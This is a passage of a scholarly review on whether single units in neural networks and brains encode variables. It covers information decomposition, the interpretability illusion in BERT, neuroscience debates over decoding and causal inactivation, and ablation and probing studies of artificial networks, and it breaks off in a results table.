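Two small circuits show how information can fail to belong to one unit. In the first, units r₁ and r₂ are each active on a random half of inputs, independently, and the label is true when exactly one of them is active (the *exclusive-or* function). Knowing the state of either unit leaves the probability that the label is true at 50%, so each unit alone carries 0 bits about the label, but both together carry 1 bit. A search that scores units one at a time would discard both.

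In the second circuit, both units are active exactly when the label is true. Each carries 1 bit, and together they still carry only 1 bit, so either can be removed without losing information. A search for the best unit would pick one of them arbitrarily. The object-recognition networks of Luo, Mok and Love showed a similar redundancy on a larger scale: decoders did almost as well without the most strongly spatial units.

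Ehrlich and colleagues point out that ordinary mutual information measures only the balance between these two effects:

I(s;r₁,r₂) − I(s;r₁) − I(s;r₂) = synergy − redundancy

The result is +1 for the exclusive-or and −1 for the copied label. A result of zero is ambiguous because two different circuits can produce it. In both, the label has two independent yes-or-no parts, for 2 bits in all. In the first circuit, r₁ copies the first part and r₂ copies the second. In the second circuit, both units copy the first part, each unit also has its own random bit, and the second part of the label is the exclusive-or of those random bits.

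| Circuit | r₁ alone | r₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copied label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One part each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Shared part plus exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The last two rows are identical, although the units in the third circuit work separately and those in the fourth both duplicate and depend on each other.

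### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate such cases. Their *partial information decomposition* splits what two units carry about a label into four parts. *Unique* information (U₁ or U₂) is available from one unit and not the other. *Redundant* information (R) is available from either. *Synergistic* information (S) is available only from both together. The parts satisfy

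I(s;r₁) = R + U₁

I(s;r₂) = R + U₂

I(s;r₁,r₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value of the label, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two units provide about that value, then average over the values. This gives the expected answers for the exclusive-or and the copied label. But it compares only amounts, and two units can provide equal amounts of different information. In the circuit where each unit copies a different part of the label, the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the units have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy.

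Bertschinger and colleagues published a later definition in 2014 that starts from unique information. It defines the unique information of r₁ as the lowest value of I(s;r₁|r₂) across all joint distributions that preserve each unit's relation to the label. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses this definition. It separates the last two circuits correctly, but *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that it cannot be extended to more units within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative.

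Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, explain why a better formula won't resolve the disagreement. They prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

- No part is ever negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Information about a label with two components equals the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first.

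Mutual information has all three, so any decomposition must give up something people expect of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude that no formula is best in every case and that researchers should choose one to suit the problem. A paper that reports a synergy in bits should therefore name its formula and ideally repeat the calculation with another.

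Some questions can be answered without choosing a particular decomposition. As Halder and colleagues note, I(s;r₁|r₂) always equals U₁ + S. For a unit in a larger layer, the corresponding quantity is the information about s in the whole layer minus the information in the layer without that unit. It is zero if the other units already carry all the information that the unit does, and positive if the unit adds some, alone or in combination with them. This quantity is hard to estimate because decoders give a lower bound for each term, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference.

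By the same identity, a positive I(s;r|n) may come from synergy between the unit and the confound n. Later layers can use that information only if they also have access to n.

Full decompositions are possible only for very small groups, because five units give 7,579 parts and six give more than 7.8 million. Ehrlich and colleagues trained digit classifiers with layers of just five neurons so that they could compute all the parts. They then calculated how many neurons one needs to observe, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the digit. This number fell during training and from each layer to the next, approaching one in some networks. Training made the information easier to find in single neurons, at least in these small networks.

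They also tried picking five neurons at random from a larger layer, but warn against it because information that seems to require two of the chosen neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample. For example, if a third unit computes the exclusive-or of r₁ and r₂, a researcher who records only r₁ and r₂ would report a synergy between them, even though the third unit alone carries the same information.

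### Units that respond to several variables

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to several variables. Suppose x and y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit's activity is x + y and another's is x − y. If the first unit's activity is 2 or −2, it determines x. If it is 0, which happens half the time, x is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The unit therefore carries 0.5 bits about x and, by the same reasoning, 0.5 bits about y. So does the second unit. Together they determine both variables exactly, since adding the two activities gives 2x and subtracting them gives 2y. Examining the units one at a time would show only that each carries partial information about each variable.

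In AI models, the usual explanation for mixed units is *superposition*, the overlap between concepts in a network that stores more of them than it has neurons. The overlaps seldom interfere if few of the concepts occur at once, but they make a unit's score depend on which other concepts are in the data. Suppose a unit is active whenever concept A or an unrelated concept B is present, that the two never occur together, and that A occurs in 10% of inputs. If B is absent from the dataset, the unit looks like a perfect detector of A, with a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity falls to 0.57 if B also occurs in 10% of inputs, and to 0.23 if B occurs in 40%.

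*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAE features can have the same problem. One feature may cover several concepts, and isolating a single concept may take several features. A feature in the simplest kind of SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from everything else. Requiring several features to be active together can isolate a concept surrounded by others, much as three lines enclose a triangle. Even this fails if some non-examples lie among the examples.

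Zhang and colleagues add that whether a unit counts as responding to several concepts depends on human vocabulary. A unit that is active on both tigers and cars might be detecting one pattern that people have no word for. The researcher's label would then be wrong even though the unit has one consistent role.

### The same neuron on different datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron can seem to encode different things on different datasets. The paper examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked coherent, so a researcher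 with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the interpretation.

In Bolukbasi and colleagues' test of how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. But random directions in the activity, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, gave patterns in 82% of cases.

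Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activity. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together within it. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction means nothing. But 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they tested, far more than chance would produce, showed the same relation in all four datasets, with the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose.

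*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next word may be less prone to the illusion, because their effect on the output is more likely to be consistent across contexts. The paper also draws its examples from varied datasets, but concedes that a neuron might still be strongly active in only one kind of text.

### Synergy in language models

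Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to large language models. They studied *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text, except in one model, where they studied *experts*, which are blocks that the model switches on only for some tokens. They recorded the overall size of each component's output at every step while the model wrote 100 tokens, and measured how pairs of components jointly predicted their own next values. Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

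They then removed components in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered them least. The last result would be expected if other heads carry the same information as a redundant one.

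The result is evidence that scoring components one at a time can miss important ones, but it reveals little about what any of them represents. The measure concerns the heads' own future activity rather than a labelled variable, and it represents that activity by the size of each head's output, which leaves out most of what the output contains. The analysis doesn't cover the neurons in the models' other main component, the *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs). As Riedl and Rosas note, it also detects only synergy between pairs.

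Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the damage might be due to the layer rather than the synergy. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate these explanations. The measure also defines redundancy as the smaller of two amounts, as Williams and Beer do. Under that definition, two heads that never interact can get a positive synergy score if each one's activity predicts its own next value.

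Other recent studies apply information decomposition to larger parts of a system, so they cannot support claims about what a single neuron encodes. Halder and colleagues decompose the information that successive written steps of a model's reasoning provide about its final answer, which identifies repetitive steps more accurately than comparing the steps' similarity. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the method to check models that are meant to have forgotten something, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text.

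### The case for single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give good evidence that single neurons are still often a reasonable place to look. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly. Fixing only those 200 neurons removed nearly all of it.

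SAE features did no better than neurons for circuits of the same size, and they have drawbacks that neurons lack. An SAE only approximates the network's activity, so part of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. It may also split one concept across several features.

The results depend heavily on which values are counted as neurons. Arora and colleagues measured activity inside the MLP, just after each neuron applies its nonlinear function. Circuits built from the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed, had to be about 100 times larger. They suggest that because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it encourages the network to line up its features with individual neurons. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, which have no such function of their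 own. This may partly explain why random directions looked just as meaningful there.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on a list of labels, but it is about sets of neurons rather than individual ones. The choice between a singular and a plural verb is only 1 bit, so if 100 or 200 neurons contribute to it, most of them must carry partial or overlapping information. Someone who claims that one of them encodes grammatical number still needs to show what it adds to the others.

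## What did neuroscience learn from its dispute over decoding?

The fourth premise of the encoding claim is that the network uses the information a unit carries. Neuroscientists have argued about this for roughly two decades, since they began training classifiers to work out from brain scans what a person was looking at. The classifiers succeeded in many parts of the brain, and researchers often took a success to show what that part represents.

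### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named this inference the *decoder's dictum*. Under the dictum, being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it.

In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner looks at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures a signal related to blood flow in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each voxel to predict the tilt. If it beats chance on held-out data, the activity carries information about the tilt.

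Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument from this result to the conclusion that the region represents tilt. If a region represents tilt, later areas must be able to recover the tilt from its activity, so some decoder for it must exist. Later areas cannot add to the information in the retina, so they instead put it into a format the brain can easily use. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, which a single neuron could also do, so the classifier can stand in for the brain's own decoder, and any information it can read is in a usable format.

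Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers, because a powerful enough one could extract almost any feature from a region, including features that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". These classifiers use any difference between the conditions that improves their score, and nothing ensures that the brain uses the same difference.

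Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons that respond most to the same orientation are grouped in columns. Everyone agrees that V1 represents orientation, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of it. But the columns are smaller than a typical voxel, so it is unclear how the classifiers do this. They may rely on slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, on a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even here, successful decoding doesn't show that the classifier uses the same representation as the brain.

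Higher accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Most neurons in the middle temporal area, MT, respond selectively to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in one scanning study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Failure to decode a variable is also weak evidence that a region doesn't encode it. In another study, researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of part of the macaque brain, even though recordings from single neurons there show that identity strongly affects their responses.

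### What decoding and encoding models can show

A decoding model predicts the stimulus from brain activity, and an encoding model predicts the activity from the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that either can show that the stimulus and the activity share information. The direction matters when a researcher wants to test a theory of what the brain computes. An encoding model that predicts the response of visual cortex from an image runs in the same direction as the brain, so it can serve as a hypothesis about how the brain produces that response. A decoder that predicts the image from the response runs in the opposite direction, but one that predicts a person's answers from the response, including the errors and reaction times, runs in the same direction as the brain.

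Pohl and colleagues similarly distinguish a decoder that models how the brain reads its own activity from one that only measures how much information that activity contains. They add that the brain can use nonlinear codes, so researchers have to find out by experiment how complex its codes are.

The conclusion a researcher can draw from a decoder also depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a classifier that distinguishes responses to one photograph of a cat from responses to one photograph of a dog. If it works on new responses to the same two photographs, this shows only that the photographs produce different activity, as they already do in the retina. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the classifier on photographs of other cats and dogs. Even then, the classifier might depend on the shape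 of the ears or of the eyes, and telling these possibilities apart requires artificial images that contain only some of the features.

Researchers often look at a decoder's weights to find out where the information is, but the weights can mislead. Suppose that the activity of one voxel is s + n, where s is the stimulus and n is independent noise, and that the activity of a second voxel is just n. The second voxel carries no information about the stimulus. But the best linear decoder subtracts it from the first, since

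(s + n) − n = s

The two weights are 1 and −1, so a map of their sizes would show both voxels as equally important. The opposite error can occur when two voxels carry the same information, because the fitting procedure may give one of them a large weight and the other almost none. Probes on artificial networks have the same problem.

Encoding models have a related weakness, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the *feature fallacy*. Suppose a neuron's response to a picture is 3a + b, where a is the picture's brightness and b is its contrast. This equals 2(a + b) + (a − b), so a model built on the sum and difference of brightness and contrast fits equally well. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the brain uses brightness and contrast in particular. Assumptions about which weights are likely reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that we learn little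 from the success of a single model, and that researchers should compare many.

Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes two conclusions that might be drawn from a successful decoder. The predictive conclusion is that the activity reliably indicates that some mental process is occurring. The functional conclusion is that the activity is part of the mechanism that carries out the process. Weiskopf argues that in many studies, researchers draw the functional conclusion from evidence for the predictive one. In one study, a classifier could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It would be strange to conclude that all of these areas have the function of processing rewards and punishments.

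Weiskopf's deeper reason is that classifiers are not built to track causes. A classifier learns a boundary between two sets of patterns, and it works equally well whether the labels caused the patterns or the reverse. It also can't show what would happen if someone changed the neural activity.

### Information that reaches behaviour

Relating a decoding result to what the person does can strengthen it. In a 2007 study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged the shapes of objects. Shape category could be decoded from early visual cortex whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later region, the lateral occipital complex, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later region guided the answers. In 2018, Grootswagers and colleagues similarly reported that object category was decodable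 across much of the visual system, but that only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the objects.

Ritchie and colleagues think a correlation with behaviour is still not enough, because a region can carry information that closely follows what the brain uses without being where the brain reads it. They would give more weight to a result in which the structure of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people are slower to categorise an object close to the boundary between two categories. In two experiments, patterns of brain activity closer to a classifier's boundary went with slower responses. In another study, the similarities between activity patterns matched people's ratings of how similar the objects were.

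Such results make it much less likely that the classifier uses an arbitrary difference between conditions. But the objection that Ritchie and colleagues raise against simpler correlations may still apply. An area that merely receives a copy of the representation could have the same structure, and would then predict reaction times equally well. Ritchie and colleagues describe these studies as a way forward, but not as sufficient.

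Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, distinguished more directly between the information that brain activity carries and the information that the brain uses. They recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity (*magnetoencephalography*, or MEG) while 30 people watched sequences of twelve small discs. Each disc's position gave noisy evidence about an underlying average, which participants estimated at the end. After the sixth disc, they either judged whether the average lay to the left or right of a line, or saw a cue that indicated the correct side 75% of the time. The next two discs influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with the judgement or cue than if they contradicted it.

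This confirmation bias could have arisen because the brain encoded the contradictory evidence less precisely, or because it encoded that evidence equally well but used it less. In visual areas of the parietal cortex, Park and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information the activity carried about the two kinds of disc. But the *intersection information*, a statistical measure of how much of the information about the disc also informed the final estimate, was higher for the discs that agreed. This difference tended to be larger in people whose behaviour was more biased.

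Park and colleagues suggest that the activity and the brain's way of reading it may stop matching. Suppose that two units both become more active as a disc moves to the right. A later area could get the disc's position by adding their activity, but not by subtracting one from the other, because the changes would cancel. A decoder with access to both units would find the same information whether the later area added or subtracted.

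The evidence for equal encoding is moderate. When there was a cue, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, but only about three times as likely after people's own judgements. Park and colleagues also measured the information in each component of the activity separately and averaged the results, so they could have missed a difference in what the components carry jointly. The analysis is correlational, but it still gives good reason to think that the use of information can change from moment to moment while the amount stays roughly the same.

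### Who reads the code?

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, criticized the word "coding" itself. A code needs a reader who knows what its signals stand for. An experimenter knows which stimulus produced which response, but the brain has only the activity. If we say another part of the brain decodes the activity, we have to explain how that part understands the result, and adding another reader repeats the problem.

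Brette gives the example of heart cells, which fire faster when a person runs. Their firing rate therefore carries information about running speed, but this hardly makes it a code for speed. *Neural coding* (2019), Brette's reply to the published commentaries, gives another example, adaptation. Many sensory neurons fire less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers often say that this increases the information the neurons transmit. Brette objects that only someone who knows how the neuron has adapted can use the extra information.

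The difference can be large. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for a dim light and 20 for a bright one, but 5 and 10 after it adapts. Dim and bright lights are equally common, and so are the neuron's adapted and unadapted states. An experimenter who knows the state can always identify the light, and so gets 1 bit of information about it. A later neuron that receives only the spikes cannot tell which light produced a count of 10, which occurs half the time, so it gets 0.5 bits. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what the later neuron could use.

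The journal published many replies. Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that there is no reader in the head, but thinks Brette is "preaching to the converted". For Harnad, cognitive science is the study of what organisms can do and how they do it, and the relevant theory is Turing's account of computation, not Shannon's account of communication.

*Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019) defends coding as a form of analysis by decomposition, in which researchers divide a system into parts and work out what each part contributes. It argues that such analyses are coherent and that models of the brain depend on them. It also says, in a passage that Brette quotes, that simple relations between pairs of parts are compatible with loops in the system as a whole. Brette replies with the example of three gears that each touch the other two. Any two would turn together, but all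 three are stuck, and studying them in pairs would never reveal this.

Gallistel, another defender, points out that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract the sun's direction from its intended course, and infers that its brain must encode these angles. Brette answers that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts *as if* it performed the subtraction. De-Wit and colleagues concede more, and say that researchers should ask what the brain could decode from the activity instead of what an experimenter could. Brette considers even this a metaphor, because the brain never turns its activity back into a description of the stimulus. That is a fair complaint about the word "decode", but it doesn't count against the claim that the brain uses the information, because a later area can respond differently to leftward and rightward motion without reconstructing the direction.

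The reply with the clearest consequences for experiments is Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*. They say that when neuroscientists write that neurons encode a stimulus, they usually mean that the neurons *mediate* its effect on behaviour, so that the stimulus changes the neurons and the neurons change the behaviour. If the neurons r were the only route from the stimulus s to the behaviour b, one could calculate their effect from recordings alone:

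effect of r on b = cov(s,b) / cov(s,r)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two variables change together. Suppose a neuron fires 10 more spikes when dots move right than when they move left, and a monkey chooses "right" 60 percentage points more often. The formula implies that each spike adds 6 percentage points. But if the motion affected the choice entirely through other, unrecorded neurons, the measurements would be the same and this neuron's true effect would be zero. Jones and Kording conclude that recordings of a tiny share of the brain's neurons cannot support claims about mediation.

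Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) explain that randomising the stimulus lets an experimenter make causal claims about how the stimulus affects both the neurons and the behaviour. Claims about which features of the neural response support the behaviour remain correlational.

Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable:

- The neurons' activity is related to both the stimulus and the behaviour.
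- The behaviour disappears when the neurons are inactivated.
- Activating the neurons produces the behaviour.
- The same activity does not occur in parallel pathways.

Brette doubts that such evidence is enough, and gives the example of an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and anyone who decides to arrive earlier will find one too, so we would conclude from both observation and intervention that arriving late causes the problem. Yet if everyone came earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park. The causal claim is true of each employee as long as the others arrive at their usual times, but we can't rely on it to understand how the car park works.

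### Stimulating and silencing neurons

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in monkeys' area MT and biased the monkeys' reports towards the direction of motion that those neurons prefer. This is strong evidence that the monkeys used these neurons' activity to judge motion, because the change in behaviour depended on what the neurons respond to. If the current had only disrupted the monkeys' vision, it should have made them less accurate without favouring that direction.

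Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in rhesus macaques that judged the direction of motion. They recorded from both areas and temporarily silenced each with drugs. Silencing MT impaired the monkeys' judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them, even though fluctuations in firing correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices in LIP and only weakly in MT. LIP had looked like the obvious place for the decision to form, because of these correlations and because its neurons' firing resembled a running total of the evidence.

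LIP does affect other behaviour. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that when monkeys are free to look at either of two targets, silencing LIP makes them choose targets on the side opposite the silenced area less often. A similar question arises for parietal neurons, including some reported in LIP, that respond to the number of items in a picture. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* tested the region by silencing it and found no support for a unique role in judging number. The paper suggests that these neurons may belong to a more general system for whatever distinction currently matters to the animal.

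Later work complicated the result for motion. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were initially right on about 60% of the trials where that target was correct, and on 80% to 100% of the trials where the other target was correct.

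The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by 500. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received repeated injections of the same drug. Recordings showed that LIP's neurons were still silent, so LIP had not recovered. Two of the monkeys also still preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end of a session. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other neurons had taken over LIP's part in the task, although they don't know which ones.

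Jeurissen and colleagues also offer reasons why Katz and colleagues found no effect. The earlier experiment silenced a smaller volume of tissue, so nearby neurons may have compensated quickly, and its dots included conspicuous movements that may have made it unnecessary to accumulate evidence over time. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has yet tested them separately. The 2022 results show that a lack of effect is weak evidence against a causal role, especially if the researcher averages over a long session. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that inferring a causal role from an effect can also fail, because silencing one area can disturb others that depend on it.

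LIP would fail two of Jones and Kording's criteria, since the monkeys soon performed the task without it and several other areas show similar activity. These failures would not show that LIP contributes nothing when it is intact. The criteria therefore work better as kinds of evidence that can accumulate than as conditions that every cause must meet.

Combining recording with silencing can also distinguish the signals within one area. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice-related signals in visual areas MT and V4 before and after inactivation, to separate the part that contributes to the choice from the part that does not.

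### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the right answer for the brain, so it is hard to tell whether these methods would find it. In 2017, Jonas and Kording therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games and that engineers understand completely. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) explains that the chip stood in for the brain and three classic games for behaviour.

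The researchers could record everything in a simulation of the chip and remove any transistor they liked. Removing certain transistors stopped one game while the others still ran. Those transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, and the games differ in which operations they need. A similar result in a brain might still lead people to speak of an area for Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns in the data, but not the organisation that an engineer would describe. Jonas and Kording (2023), in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, say the study reveals flaws in the typical analysis methods of neuroscience.

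A microprocessor differs from a brain in many ways. Specialised neurons are more plausible than specialised transistors, because evolution and learning shape neurons for particular tasks, while the microprocessor's designers wanted it to run any program. The example still shows that an effect limited to one behaviour doesn't reveal what a part does, even when the intervention is exact.

### What carries over to artificial networks

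Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so they don't face Jones and Kording's problem of unrecorded neurons. But complete recordings don't settle which units matter. If two units always have the same activity, as in the circuit with a copied label, recording can't show which of them later layers read. Neuroscientists can also get evidence from variation in neural responses. A monkey's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same stimulus, and researchers can check whether these fluctuations predict its choices. Most artificial networks are deterministic, so they have no such fluctuations.

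Interventions make up for this. A researcher can run a language model twice on the same statement, change one unit by a chosen amount in the second run, and attribute any difference in later activity to that change. The intervention directly changes only that unit, whereas a drug injected into a brain can spread into neighbouring tissue. Researchers can also repeat the experiment exactly on thousands of statements and compare the network with an untrained copy, which is impossible with an animal's brain.

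A network whose weights stay fixed during the test cannot learn to do without a unit, so the monkeys' slow recovery has no direct counterpart there. The network can still compensate immediately. If a second unit already carries the same information and later layers use both, removing the truth unit may change nothing, even though it normally contributes to the answer. The researcher would have to remove both units to see the effect.

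A classifier can use information that the system itself does not use, which is as much of a problem in artificial networks as in brains. Each layer of a language model may have thousands of units, and a probe will use any combination of them that separates true statements from false ones. In an artificial network, unlike in a brain, researchers can check whether later layers respond to that combination.

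Exact interventions also do not rule out confounds. Suppose activating the truth unit makes a language model accept false statements. This shows that the unit affects the answer, but the unit might represent a confident style, which the model treats as a sign of truth. To distinguish the two, the researcher still needs false statements written confidently and true statements written hesitantly.

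## Do artificial networks use the information their units carry?

Researchers can score each unit in an artificial network on how much information it carries about a variable and on how much the network's output worsens when they remove the unit. If the network uses the information its units carry, the two scores should be positively correlated across units.

### Selective units and damaged classes

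Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made this comparison in three image classifiers. Their main score was *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. Selectivity ranges from 0, for a unit that is equally active for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's errors grew. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the growth in errors was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing unselective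 ones. The early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relation.

A unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information between the unit and the class. Mutual information was somewhat related to a unit's importance in the very early and very late layers of one network, but it "was generally a poor predictor of unit importance".

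Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of the damage from removing a unit. They studied networks that recognise types of places and objects. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered one network's accuracy over 365 types of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

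Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the class it affected most. The largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero even for a useless unit, so this measure needs a control. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, which did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing real units. Selectivity also helped predict which class would be worst affected. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity scores of some networks identified that class correctly for 38% of the units in other networks, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

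The two groups' results are compatible. If a unit encodes beds, removing it should make bedrooms harder to recognise, but we have no reason to expect it to affect airports much. Redundancy may also hide the role of selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units but found selectivity beneficial when many units were removed cumulatively.

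A network may also use selective units even if it could have learned its task without them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. The networks could learn their task without selectivity, and in some cases did better. But a network that did develop a bed unit may still depend on it.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked for a better predictor of the damage caused by removing units. For each class, they sorted the units in a layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activity. Linear probes identified the class best from the most selective groups, including groups that were selective *against* the class. Removing most of these groups caused little damage. Large damage came mainly from removing the group that was both the most selective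 and the most active. This held in four networks, though in two of them other groups mattered too.

Part of this result may follow from the method, because setting a very active unit to zero makes a larger change than silencing a nearly inactive one. But it also points to a real gap in the other scores, which ignore the scale of a unit's activity. Dividing that activity by 100 changes neither the unit's mutual information with the class nor the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, but the next layer receives a signal only a hundredth as strong.

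### Information that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every sentence in the training data had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. Probes could still tell past from present using these networks' activity, with about 80% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Training on mixed tenses made almost no difference. In one design, the probe scored 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone.

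Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. With random initial embeddings, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, and varying tense in training again made little difference.

Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task that involved no language. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. These experiments show that training can leave decodable information in a network even when it doesn't help with the task. They don't show that the trained networks ignore the information, because Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether changing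 it would change the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made such changes in BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT could still predict words, which it had done with 94% accuracy before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

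| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
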